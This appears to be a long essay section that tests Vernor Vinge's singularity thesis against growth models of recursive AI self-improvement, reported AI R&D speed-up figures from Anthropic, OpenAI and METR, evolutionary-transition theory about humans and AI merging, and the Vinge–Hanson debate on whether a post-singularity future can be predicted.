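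The share of code that AI writes is the wrong share to put into the formula. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, but this doesn't mean that its research went five times faster, because researchers also choose questions, wait for experiments and interpret the results. *递归自我改进* (2026), a survey on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reports that AI writes more than 75 per cent of Google's production code, but that only 11.9 per cent of code changes involved very little human interaction.

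A commenter on a post by the METR researcher Thomas Kwa considered a research team that spends half its time on things other than coding. If research needs code and everything else in fixed proportions, even instant coding can only double the team's output. A team that produced eight times as much code wouldn't need much of it.

The formula can also underestimate the speedup, because people may not go on doing the remaining work in the same way. An AI system might help them do it faster or make some of it unnecessary. If programming took very little time, a team could test twenty ideas instead of spending a month deciding which one to test, provided it had enough computers.

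### Thorstad's doubts about sustained growth

Thorstad argues against the hypothesis that self-improving machines will keep accelerating until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, which is a stronger claim than Vinge's definition requires. He is willing to assume that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to human intelligence, but he doubts that their intelligence would grow in this way.

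Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish go first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs that American regulators approved. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Chip makers kept Moore's law going between 1971 and 2014 only by spending far more on research, because research productivity fell by a factor of eighteen. Thorstad argues that better researchers cannot escape this pattern, because the problems themselves get harder.

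Economists have a way to include this in the growth model. Let $\lambda$ measure how much extra research labour helps. It is usually below 1, because researchers get in each other's way and duplicate work. Let $\beta$ measure how quickly ideas become harder to find. If $A$ is the efficiency of AI software, machines do all the research and the number of chips stays constant, then

$$k = 1 + \lambda - \beta.$$

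Harder ideas therefore don't rule out a runaway. With $\lambda = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.5$, $k$ is 1.2 and growth accelerates. With $\beta = 1$, $k$ is 0.7 and the growth rate falls. Moore's law shows that more labour can make up for harder problems for a long time. Research effort grew by about 7 per cent a year, which offset an eighteenfold fall in research productivity over 43 years. The supply of machine researchers could grow much faster than that because companies can copy them, although every copy needs a computer to run on.

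Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck can stop an explosion. If nine-tenths of the steps in a process speed up and the rest don't, the whole process can go at most ten times faster. Some steps, such as mining materials, building factories and generating power, are slow for physical reasons. This is a strong argument against endless growth, but a tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of AI research into a year. Whether that would be enough to reach superhuman intelligence depends on how far away it was to begin with.

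His physical limits also imply that growth must stop, but we can infer very little from them about where. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and engineers can push only so much power through a chip before it overheats. But a human brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level intelligence is physically possible on far less power than a data centre uses.

Thorstad's last argument is that computing power has grown exponentially while performance in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding has improved only linearly. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of about 33 million, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that the chess example depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so every 400 points multiply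 a player's odds of winning by ten. A program that gains 400 points every few years is therefore improving linearly in its rating but exponentially in its odds. This doesn't help believers in an explosion much, though, because they have no better scale to demonstrate one.

Thorstad is most persuasive about the burden of proof. Chalmers claimed that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in design ability, and he gave Turing's computer as an example. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. An explosion requires strong feedback through many rounds of improvement, and one early success is no evidence of that.

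### Signs in the economy

In "Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?" (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of a singularity in national statistics. He argued that whether one is coming depends on how easily information and machines can replace other goods and workers.

Whether cheaper computing speeds up overall growth depends partly on consumer demand. When computing gets cheaper, people buy more of it but may still spend less on it overall. If the price halves and they buy only 50 per cent more, their spending falls by a quarter. Computing then makes up a smaller share of the economy, and overall growth depends more on things that improve slowly, such as housing and care. For cheap computing to keep speeding up growth across the whole economy, people would have to devote a growing share of their spending to it.

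If machines replaced workers without limit, productivity should grow faster and faster, and nearly all income should eventually go to the owners of capital. Nordhaus found that capital's share of income had risen, but most of his other tests were negative, and he concluded that an economic singularity was not near.

His data predate today's AI systems. His tests would also detect a singularity late, because a company could build a superhuman machine well before it affected a whole country's productivity. His results are therefore stronger evidence against a runaway already transforming the economy than against one starting inside a laboratory.

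### What AI companies report

Anthropic published the most direct measure in September 2026. It said that Claude "led" under 1 per cent of the company's AI research and development in February and 26 per cent in August. Claude still worked under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the rise may partly reflect generous ratings. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company had said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though less than twofold.

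OpenAI's "automated research intern", which it also announced in September, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to step in on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The futurist Ramez Naam was sceptical of a fast takeoff in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), and read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

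OpenAI's later figures are harder to interpret that way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' estimated success rate rose between March and October from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents working autonomously succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. By the bottleneck formula, the kinds of work agents do badly limit the overall speed-up more than the kinds they do well increase it.

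The tasks in these counts have a clear goal. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues tested something closer to real research in "Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?". They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, and newer models may do better, but the agents failed at deciding what to investigate and what the evidence showed. These skills are hard to score automatically and therefore hard to train.

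In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report that no AI system known to the public sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Good's argument would begin to apply in full at roughly the point when a system could do these things.

### An outside look at Anthropic

The strongest evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its researchers between August and October.

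They relied partly on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the reason. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AI itself caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. On that estimate, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

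This is more than the formula gives if Claude only replaced people in the work it led. Even if that 26 per cent of the work had previously taken 26 per cent of people's working time and now took none, research would have gone at most 1.35 times faster. The remaining gain would have to come from Claude's help with work that people led. Staff interviewed by METR likewise said that research advanced mainly with AI assistance, not through fully autonomous contributions. For now, the feedback looks more like Vinge's intelligence amplification than like a machine redesigning itself, though METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

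METR warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real progress. Progress in the earlier period might also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. By METR's account, the true factor could be anywhere between 1.3 and 3.

Outsiders cannot check the most important evidence. METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He defends the redactions in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

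In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) points out that the report appeared about two weeks before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public. A company about to sell shares benefits if investors think its research is accelerating. But Anthropic's behaviour in August doesn't fit this motive very well. Brinsa reports that in the private version of its risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up just below two and called a higher figure plausible, which is less reassuring than what it told the public. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models.

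The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of pace, if AI plausibly caused it, as a warning threshold. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The error margins are too wide to distinguish 1.9 from 2.

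### From a doubled pace to a runaway

A runaway requires the pace of research to keep rising as the machines improve. A pace that doubled once and then held steady would only mean a larger $c$ in the growth model.

A one-off discovery can speed up AI progress. An April 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. These were a new kind of model, and they could have sped up progress even if AI did nothing to accelerate AI research. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the later acceleration, so readers cannot judge how well METR ruled out another such discovery.

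Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks the doubling implies a much larger speed-up in research labour. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) starts from the fact that capability depends on both training compute and methods. If training compute grows no faster than before, methods must be improving two to three times as fast for capability to advance twice as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times. Researchers have also been using up the easy ideas faster, which raises her guess to about ten times. If such gains compound, she writes, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

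Her figure is close to the one Anthropic's staff gave in informal polls, where they estimated their own speed-up at about twelve times. METR considered these answers very weak evidence. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had criticised such surveys for their small samples, their framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them 19 per cent slower.

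A tenfold speed-up in labour is also hard to reconcile with the other figures. Even if the 26 per cent of work that Claude led took no time at all, people would have to do the remaining 74 per cent more than seven times as fast. A survey of OpenAI's researchers allows a rough comparison. When asked what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, they gave a median answer of 40 per cent of their team's headcount. If a team is just as productive with agents and 60 per cent of its people, each person is working about 1.7 times as fast. The trades were hypothetical and at another company, and Anthropic's unreleased models may be more useful, but 1.7 is far below ten. Perhaps AI also helps in ways that Cotra's calculation leaves out, such as choosing more informative experiments, in which case labour would not have to speed up so much.

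Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate the feedback directly. They divided each loop by which better AI leads to still better AI into steps. For each step, they estimated the percentage change in output that follows from a 1 per cent change in input, then multiplied the results together. By their rough calculation, the loops are not yet strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself, though they seem to be getting stronger.

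The paper also distinguishes narrow from broad capability. An AI system might become very good at raising scores on AI research benchmarks without improving as much at other valuable work. Vinge's definition requires a mind that surpasses people across intellectual work, so runaway improvement confined to AI research might not produce a singularity.

In notes for METR (2026), Cunningham and a co-author called their figures very loose and said that the least certain step was how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. They also thought that none of the evidence for bottlenecks was overwhelming, so they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. METR's later assessment of Anthropic gives some reason to raise the estimate, but it doesn't show that the loops have become self-sustaining.

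### Vinge's sign of failure

In Vinge's scenario without a singularity, hardware stops improving because nobody can automate its design any further. That has not happened. Chip makers still release faster processors every year or two, and AI has begun to help design them. Huxiu reports OpenAI's claim that AI improved some chip designs by up to about 14 per cent on a combined measure of power use, performance and area. This is modest for a company's own best case, since a quantity that doubles every two years grows by 14 per cent in four and a half months.

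Hardware would still level off if transistors could not get any smaller or factories became too expensive, however well machines could design chips. Only half of Vinge's sign would then be present, but the effect on a runaway that depended on faster chips would be the same.

A plateau might also matter less now than it did in 1993, when Vinge expected intelligence to follow mostly from faster computers. METR found an acceleration that did not come from faster growth in training compute, which suggests that software improvements can drive some of the feedback on their own. They could not drive all of it indefinitely, because researchers need computers to test new methods. If labour and experiments matter equally, as Cotra assumes, a hundred times more research labour with no extra computers would make the search for better methods only ten times faster.

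### Measuring the feedback

To find out whether AI research speeds itself up enough, researchers would need to estimate $k$. They could start by tracking how much computing power it takes to train a model to a fixed standard. If that amount falls to a tenth, software efficiency, $A$, has risen tenfold. They would then compare the growth rate of $A$ at the start and end of that rise. If the numbers of chips and researchers had stayed the same and the growth rate had doubled, $10^{k-1}$ would equal 2, so $k$ would be about 1.3. If the growth rate had also stayed the same, $k$ would be 1.

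In practice companies keep buying chips and hiring people, so an experiment would be more convincing. A company could give some of its research teams the newest model and others a model from a year earlier, with equal staff and computing power, and compare their progress after several months. One trial would show how much the newer model helps, but it would take a series of trials over several generations of models to show whether that help grows faster than the problems get harder. The company would also have to record how long each generation takes to develop, because a fixed minimum development time would rule out the fastest kinds of takeoff.

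Sarma and colleagues found that AI laboratories do not systematically report how much of their research is automated, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of the improvement in their models comes from ideas that AI produced. Companies will probably keep treating the most useful figures as trade secrets. Outside evaluators could get around most of this secrecy if they were allowed to examine the figures at several companies and published an estimate of $k$ without the underlying details, but the public would still have to trust the evaluators.

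## Does the comparison with the rise of humankind hold?

In comparing the singularity to the rise of humankind, Vinge claims both that a new phase of evolution would begin and that nobody living beforehand could know what it would be like. Either claim could be true without the other. A war can surprise everyone without starting a new phase of evolution. A new phase might also begin without surprising anybody, if people and machines merged slowly and in a well-understood way.

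### What counts as a new phase

In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry defined the idea of a phase more exactly. They identified eight transitions, from the first enclosed groups of self-copying molecules to the origin of human language, and asked what they had in common. In many of them, units that could once reproduce on their own could afterwards reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. The parts often specialised, and living things gained new ways of storing and passing on information.

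Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release most of its usable energy, meet all three criteria. They descend from free-living bacteria that began living inside another microbe, probably between 1.5 and 2 billion years ago. A mitochondrion still divides much as a bacterium does, but it can't survive or multiply for long outside a cell. It supplies energy, while the rest of the cell takes in food and makes most of the mitochondrion's parts. Most of the original bacterium's genes disappeared or moved to the cell's nucleus. A human mitochondrion keeps only 37 genes, although it uses more than a thousand kinds of protein. Children almost always inherit their mitochondria from their mother, so the cell and its mitochondria pass down the generations together.

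Mitochondria and their hosts can still have conflicting interests. In many flowering plants, certain mitochondrial genes stop the plant from making pollen. Plants usually pass on mitochondria through seeds rather than pollen, so a mitochondrial gene that diverts resources from pollen to seeds can spread even when it harms the plant's other genes. Some plants have evolved nuclear genes that restore pollen production. A major evolutionary transition can therefore occur despite such conflicts, as long as selection acts on the whole strongly enough to limit them.

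Humankind is on Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's list of major evolutionary transitions mainly because of language, which let people pass on an unlimited range of information. People didn't become parts of a larger organism, as mitochondria did, and they still reproduce as individuals. A change "comparable to the rise of human life" might therefore require only a new way of passing on information, which is much less demanding than becoming part of a larger organism.

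### Humans and AI by the same criteria

In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, the evolutionary biologists Rainey and Hochberg (2025) raise the possibility of a transition of the more demanding kind. Their main model is the merger that produced mitochondria. They call the question speculative but think AI is already affecting human evolution. According to heise online's *Are humans and AI merging to form an "evolutionary individual"?*, one of their examples is that AI systems influence how people choose their partners.

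A dating app that affects who has children with whom changes natural selection among humans. But the app doesn't reproduce when a couple who met through it have a child. It is part of the couple's environment, like the climate or the price of housing.

Humans and AI do not meet the first criterion, because people can have children without AI. AI systems do depend on people, but one-sided dependence isn't enough. Modern maize, for example, can barely spread its own seeds because the kernels stay fixed to the cob, so it needs farmers to plant them, but nobody thinks a farmer and a field of maize are one organism.

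AI systems also never reproduced independently, so they had no independence to lose. Rainey addressed this difficulty in a 2026 article. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* explains that most accounts of these transitions describe mergers between entities that already exist. Rainey suggests that a lineage can also generate a new component from within itself and later incorporate it into a larger individual, which he calls an "autogenic" transition. This amendment is reasonable, since it would be odd to rule out AI merely because people made it. But the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, where Rainey works, says that human–AI systems would still have to vary, reproduce and transmit their organisation.

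Humans and AI systems already divide labour. For example, a programmer decides what a program should do, and an AI system writes much of it. But a plumber and a customer also divide labour, so this criterion means little without the first.

AI does best on the third criterion. A language model learns from the writing of millions of people and can apply what it has learned to a question nobody has asked before, which a book cannot do. Developers can also copy a trained model exactly, so every copy starts with the same knowledge, whereas each human child has to learn to read. By this standard, AI would not need to be superhuman to be a transition of the same kind as language, and it may already be one, though perhaps smaller.

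Blaise Agüera y Arcas, one of the Google researchers who expect an explosion of human–AI "centaurs", puts less weight on shared reproduction. In *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), he argues that life becomes more complex largely through symbiosis, in which separate entities come to depend on each other and combine. Part of his evidence is a computer experiment that he and his colleagues published in 2024. They filled a memory with random strings of 64 bytes, joined two of them at random, ran the result as a program, split it again and repeated the process millions of times. Although they set no goal and didn't reward copying, self-copying programs appeared and took over in many runs. Agüera y Arcas thinks small fragments of code that helped copy one another had joined into larger replicators.

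He sees people and technology as partners of the same sort, since machines can't reproduce without people, and today's population couldn't feed itself without machines. People do depend on tractors and fertiliser factories in this way, but much less on AI. If every AI system stopped working, many businesses would be in trouble, but most farms would still produce food. Symbiosis also doesn't have to end in a merger. Figs and their wasps, which Licklider took as his model, have depended on each other for tens of millions of years and are still separate organisms.

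### What selection would act on

Hendrycks pointed out that AI systems can meet the conditions for natural selection when companies copy the successful ones. But for a human–AI individual to evolve, the combinations of people and AI would have to meet those conditions.

Suppose parents gave each child a copy of the family's AI assistant, with everything it had learned about bringing up children. If the assistants differed from family to family, and some helped their families raise more children, selection could favour some combinations of family and assistant. One of Rainey's possible routes involves AI systems that pass between generations as part of human development. Even then, the family and its assistant would be more like close partners than one organism until people could no longer reproduce without the assistant.

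At present AI spreads quite differently. People get a chatbot from a company, often the same one their neighbours use, and they switch when a better one appears. Biologists call this horizontal transmission, as opposed to vertical transmission from parent to offspring. If the average user passes an assistant to $v$ people through having children and to $h$ unrelated people in each generation, its number of users grows when

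$$v + h > 1.$$

If $h$ is zero, the assistant can spread only by helping its users have more descendants. If $h$ is 0.5, it can reduce $v$ from 1 to 0.6 and still spread.

James Bull and his colleagues tested this idea in 1991 with a virus that infects bacteria. The milder strain won when the virus could pass only from a bacterium to its descendants, but the more harmful strain won when the virus could also infect new bacteria. Today's AI spreads more like flu, which passes between unrelated people, than like mitochondria, which pass from mother to child, so selection does little to tie its success to its users' reproduction. Customers may still prefer assistants that are good for them, but this ordinary market pressure doesn't begin to turn people and AI into a new organism.

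In his 2010 talk, Vinge said that the unit of natural selection might be the most important question for long-term optimism about the new era. If the unit is a copy of a model, selection favours whatever gets models copied, including flattery. If the unit is a company, selection favours models that keep the company in business. If the unit is a community of people and machines, a model that ruins its people fails along with them. Only in the last case would people be protected in the way that a cell is protected by sharing its fate with its mitochondria.

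Vinge also suggested that people might be able to create an answer. Rainey's laboratory has done this on a small scale. In an experiment published in 2014, he and his colleagues grew bacteria that form floating mats, and replaced mats that died out with descendants of mats that survived. In one version, cells that had stopped contributing to a mat seeded the next one. Over many generations, the success of the mats stopped rising and falling with the success of the cells in them. The researchers made selection act on groups by controlling how the groups reproduced.

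Governments could in principle do something similar by deciding which AI systems companies may copy and on what grounds. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* likewise says the outcome depends on governance. But as the bacteria show, a group can succeed without being good for its members.

To show that a transition like the mitochondrial one was under way, researchers would have to find families or communities that handed down their AI systems, and establish that inherited differences between these human-AI combinations affected how many descendants they left. To show that the transition was complete, they would also have to establish that the people could no longer reproduce without the AI. A human generation takes 25 years or more, so nobody could finish such a study by 2030, when Vinge's window closes.

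### From humankind to the Cambrian explosion

Vinge never applied these criteria, and his biological models changed over the years. In 1993 he used Margulis's and Cairns-Smith's theories almost interchangeably, as two versions of the idea that new life grows gradually out of old. But in Cairns-Smith's theory life replaced the crystals, while the bacteria Margulis wrote about still live as mitochondria in the cells of nearly every animal and plant. Vinge also thought the internet was recreating Margulis's vision of the biosphere as a data processor, at a million times the speed and with millions of human minds inside it.

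Three years later, Vinge (1996) looked for a gentler model of evolution in *Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?*, an essay for a British science fiction convention. He complained that people see evolution as a contest in which losers die without offspring. Bacteria compete too, but they exchange genes across a wide range of types, so the losers' genes can contribute to later solutions. He described bacterial life as a library of four billion years of solutions. He thought companies were similar because others can often use a failed firm's knowledge. He expected posthuman minds to combine to solve a difficult problem and then split into smaller minds, some perhaps no larger than a human's.

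AI developers already do something a little like this when they train one model on another's answers or average the numerical weights of two models. But the essay is comforting mainly to people who care more about knowledge than about who has it, since a bacterium still dies even if its genes survive in its rival.

The minds Vinge imagined would also lack the fairly definite boundary of a cell with mitochondria. That boundary makes it clear what is reproducing. If minds kept merging and splitting, it would be hard to say which had left descendants, and Vinge's later question about the unit of selection might have no stable answer.

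By 2010 Vinge had come to think that the Cambrian explosion might be a closer parallel than the rise of humans, which he still considered the most recent one. The Cambrian changes took millions of years, and he thought the coming era could see as much variety in decades. He wondered whether all the possible kinds of mind would appear or whether the "first-movers" would block the rest. He counted people and their near-term enhancements among the first-movers, because they would be able to keep up with early events and perhaps influence them.

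The Cambrian explosion isn't one of Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's eight transitions. Many-celled animals already existed, and the explosion increased their variety. The new comparison therefore implies many new kinds of mind, but not a new kind of individual made of people and machines. It also suggests that the early years could matter a great deal, since most of the main animal body plans had appeared by the end of the Cambrian and very few have appeared since. So far the variety of AI systems is limited, because most of the leading ones are large neural networks that a handful of companies have trained on much the same text.

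The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson placed the singularity in an even longer series of events. In "A Singular Universe of Many Singularities" (2012), he measured a system's complexity by the energy flowing through it per second per unit of mass. His figures, in watts per kilogram, are roughly 0.0002 for the Sun, 0.09 for plants, 2 to 4 for animals, 15 for a human brain and 50 for modern society. He concluded that a technological singularity would be no more significant than many earlier transitions in physical and biological evolution, and he expected people and machines to coexist.

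His ordering is suggestive, but the measure is too crude to rank machines against people. A two-kilowatt kettle that weighs two kilograms with its water has about 70 times as much energy flow per kilogram as a brain. The history better supports coexistence, because plants did not disappear when animals evolved, although plants and animals mostly use different resources. Neanderthals, who needed much the same food and land as modern humans, disappeared.

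### Goldfish, insects and people

The claim that the future is unknowable depends on the older comparison, in which posthumans are to us as we are to animals. The Cambrian comparison has no bearing on it, since no creature then was trying to predict anything. More's *Remembering Vernor Vinge* reprints a passage containing Vinge's favourite illustration. If Mark Twain were brought forward to 1997, someone could explain the modern world to him in a day or two, but a goldfish given the same explanation would stay "permanently clueless". Vinge thought that the singularity would put us in the goldfish's position, whereas ordinary technical progress puts us in Twain's.

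Hanson objected in 1998 that a goldfish can't understand us because it can't form abstract ideas at all, so the size of the gap between its intelligence and ours hardly matters. People have language, logic and a theory of computation, and they use these to study minds quite unlike their own. Hanson expected humans to be able to learn any new concepts they needed. He also pointed out that groups already understand and manage things too complex for any one member.

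Damien Sullivan, another participant, made the objection more precise. A person with enough paper and patience can carry out any computation step by step, which no goldfish can do. On this view, the gap between a superhuman mind and ours would be like the gap between a large computer and a small one, rather than the gap between a computer and a wristwatch.

However, a person working at one step a second would need about 32 million years to follow what a machine does in one second at $10^{15}$ steps a second, and might follow every step without seeing the point of any of them. Sullivan's argument supports the idea that nothing computable is permanently beyond human understanding, but it doesn't show that people could understand posthumans soon enough for it to be useful.

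A more practical test is whether people can learn from machines that already surpass them at something. Lisa Schut and her colleagues tried this in "Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap" (2025). They searched the chess program AlphaZero for ideas that did not appear in human games, and gave four top grandmasters puzzles based on them. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, all four did better on new puzzles of the same kind. Four players without a control group are weak evidence, and the researchers had chosen ideas that seemed teachable. Still, the grandmasters appeared to learn from the machine, which makes them much more like Twain than like the goldfish.

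The programmer Hal Finney questioned the animal comparison. Insects don't understand people, he wrote, but they don't understand anything else either, so it is fairer to ask whether their built-in responses work as well on humans as on the rest of the world. Often they do. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people who want to catch them, and cockroaches thrive in our kitchens. Finney thought we might likewise predict some simple things about posthumans without coming close to understanding them.

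This kind of prediction may not be enough to keep anyone safe. Rocky Mountain locusts could fly away from a person, but they had no response to agriculture. Their swarms, sometimes numbering in the trillions, crossed the American plains in the 1870s, yet the species was extinct by the early twentieth century. The leading explanation is that farmers destroyed its eggs when they ploughed and irrigated the river valleys where it bred.

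### How much Vinge gave up

In his replies, Vinge mainly defended his milder claim that progress would be "qualitatively" less understandable, which he considered very credible. His intuition still favoured the strong version, but he said he found a view closer to Hanson's increasingly plausible.

Vinge still thought the change would be unusually large. When another participant suggested that the singularity was only a horizon that recedes as people advance, Vinge compared the change to a fertilised egg becoming a child. He thought the difference was too great to describe the child as simply an enhanced egg. The example is more about identity than about knowledge, since an egg can't predict anything.

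Hanson was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and then discussed the timing. He wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants might become almost unimaginable over a billion years. Vinge thought this could happen within a few years of the first superhuman machines.

Vinge again argued for such speed on the grounds that machines could test solutions much faster than people can in their heads. Hanson replied that human progress had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years without brains running any faster, and that computers had since become much faster without much change in the pace of progress. Finney suggested that there might be a threshold, and that computers were still too small a part of the world's total thinking power to matter. Hanson answered that even if computers came to dominate that total, the economy might double only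 every two years or so, and he wasn't sure that was fast enough for Vinge.

Both of Hanson's examples count against a simple link between processor speed and progress, though Finney's threshold could explain the second. But Hanson's two-year doubling time would not be reassuring, because the world economy, which now takes more than twenty years to double, would grow 32-fold in a decade. Many people would find that world hard to understand even if economists could describe its growth.

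### Predicting some things without the details

Part of the disagreement comes from treating prediction as all or nothing. The physicist Michael Nielsen argued in the same exchange that an event is predictable to some extent if we have reason to think some outcomes are more likely than others. Nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would win the 1996 American presidential election, but people had good reason to expect it. The world after the singularity would be completely unpredictable only if we had no reason to prefer any forecast to any other.

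An amateur chess player can't predict a leading engine's moves, because someone who could would play as well as the engine, but can be almost certain of losing to it. Yudkowsky later named this "Vingean uncertainty". The amateur can predict the result because the engine is known to be trying to win. Bostrom argued in 1998 that people might similarly foresee where a superintelligence would take the world if they knew its values, which its makers might be able to choose. If the makers failed to give it the values they intended, people couldn't rely on those values to predict the outcome.

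Some predictions don't depend on values. Nielsen gave the example of relativity, which seems to rule out faster-than-light signals no matter how intelligent the sender is. He also mentioned computing problems that no machine could solve efficiently. Vinge accepted these as good counterexamples to his earlier suggestion that any goal humans could state and objectively measure would be attainable after the singularity. But such limits still leave a very wide range of possible futures, including a galaxy full of flourishing people and a galaxy with no people at all.

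Economics, on which Hanson relied, might narrow the range further. If many separate agents compete for limited energy and materials, the agents that use these resources well will tend to grow, whatever else they want. But this reasoning applies only if agents stay separate long enough to compete. If minds could copy and merge parts of themselves, as Vinge expected, it might be unclear who was trading with whom. What the unit of selection would be therefore matters for prediction as well as for evolution.

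Vinge acted as though some prediction was possible. Hanson had asked him to rebuke fans who used the word "unknowable" to shut down discussion. Vinge answered that he enjoyed speculating about superhumans, and that if the takeoff was soft, such speculation was "a matter of life and death". That answer would make little sense if every guess were equally good.

One correct and fairly specific forecast would refute the claim that nothing can be known beforehand, if it wasn't a lucky guess, but nobody can check a forecast until after the singularity. Researchers can test the milder claim now by asking people to predict the behavior of AI systems that are slightly better than them at a task, and then of systems that are far better. People would predict each system's next action, its final result and some things it would be unable to do. If all three kinds of forecast became worthless as the gap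 widened, that would support Vinge's view. If only the forecasts of the next action did, Hanson would have the better case, at least for machines whose goals people have chosen.
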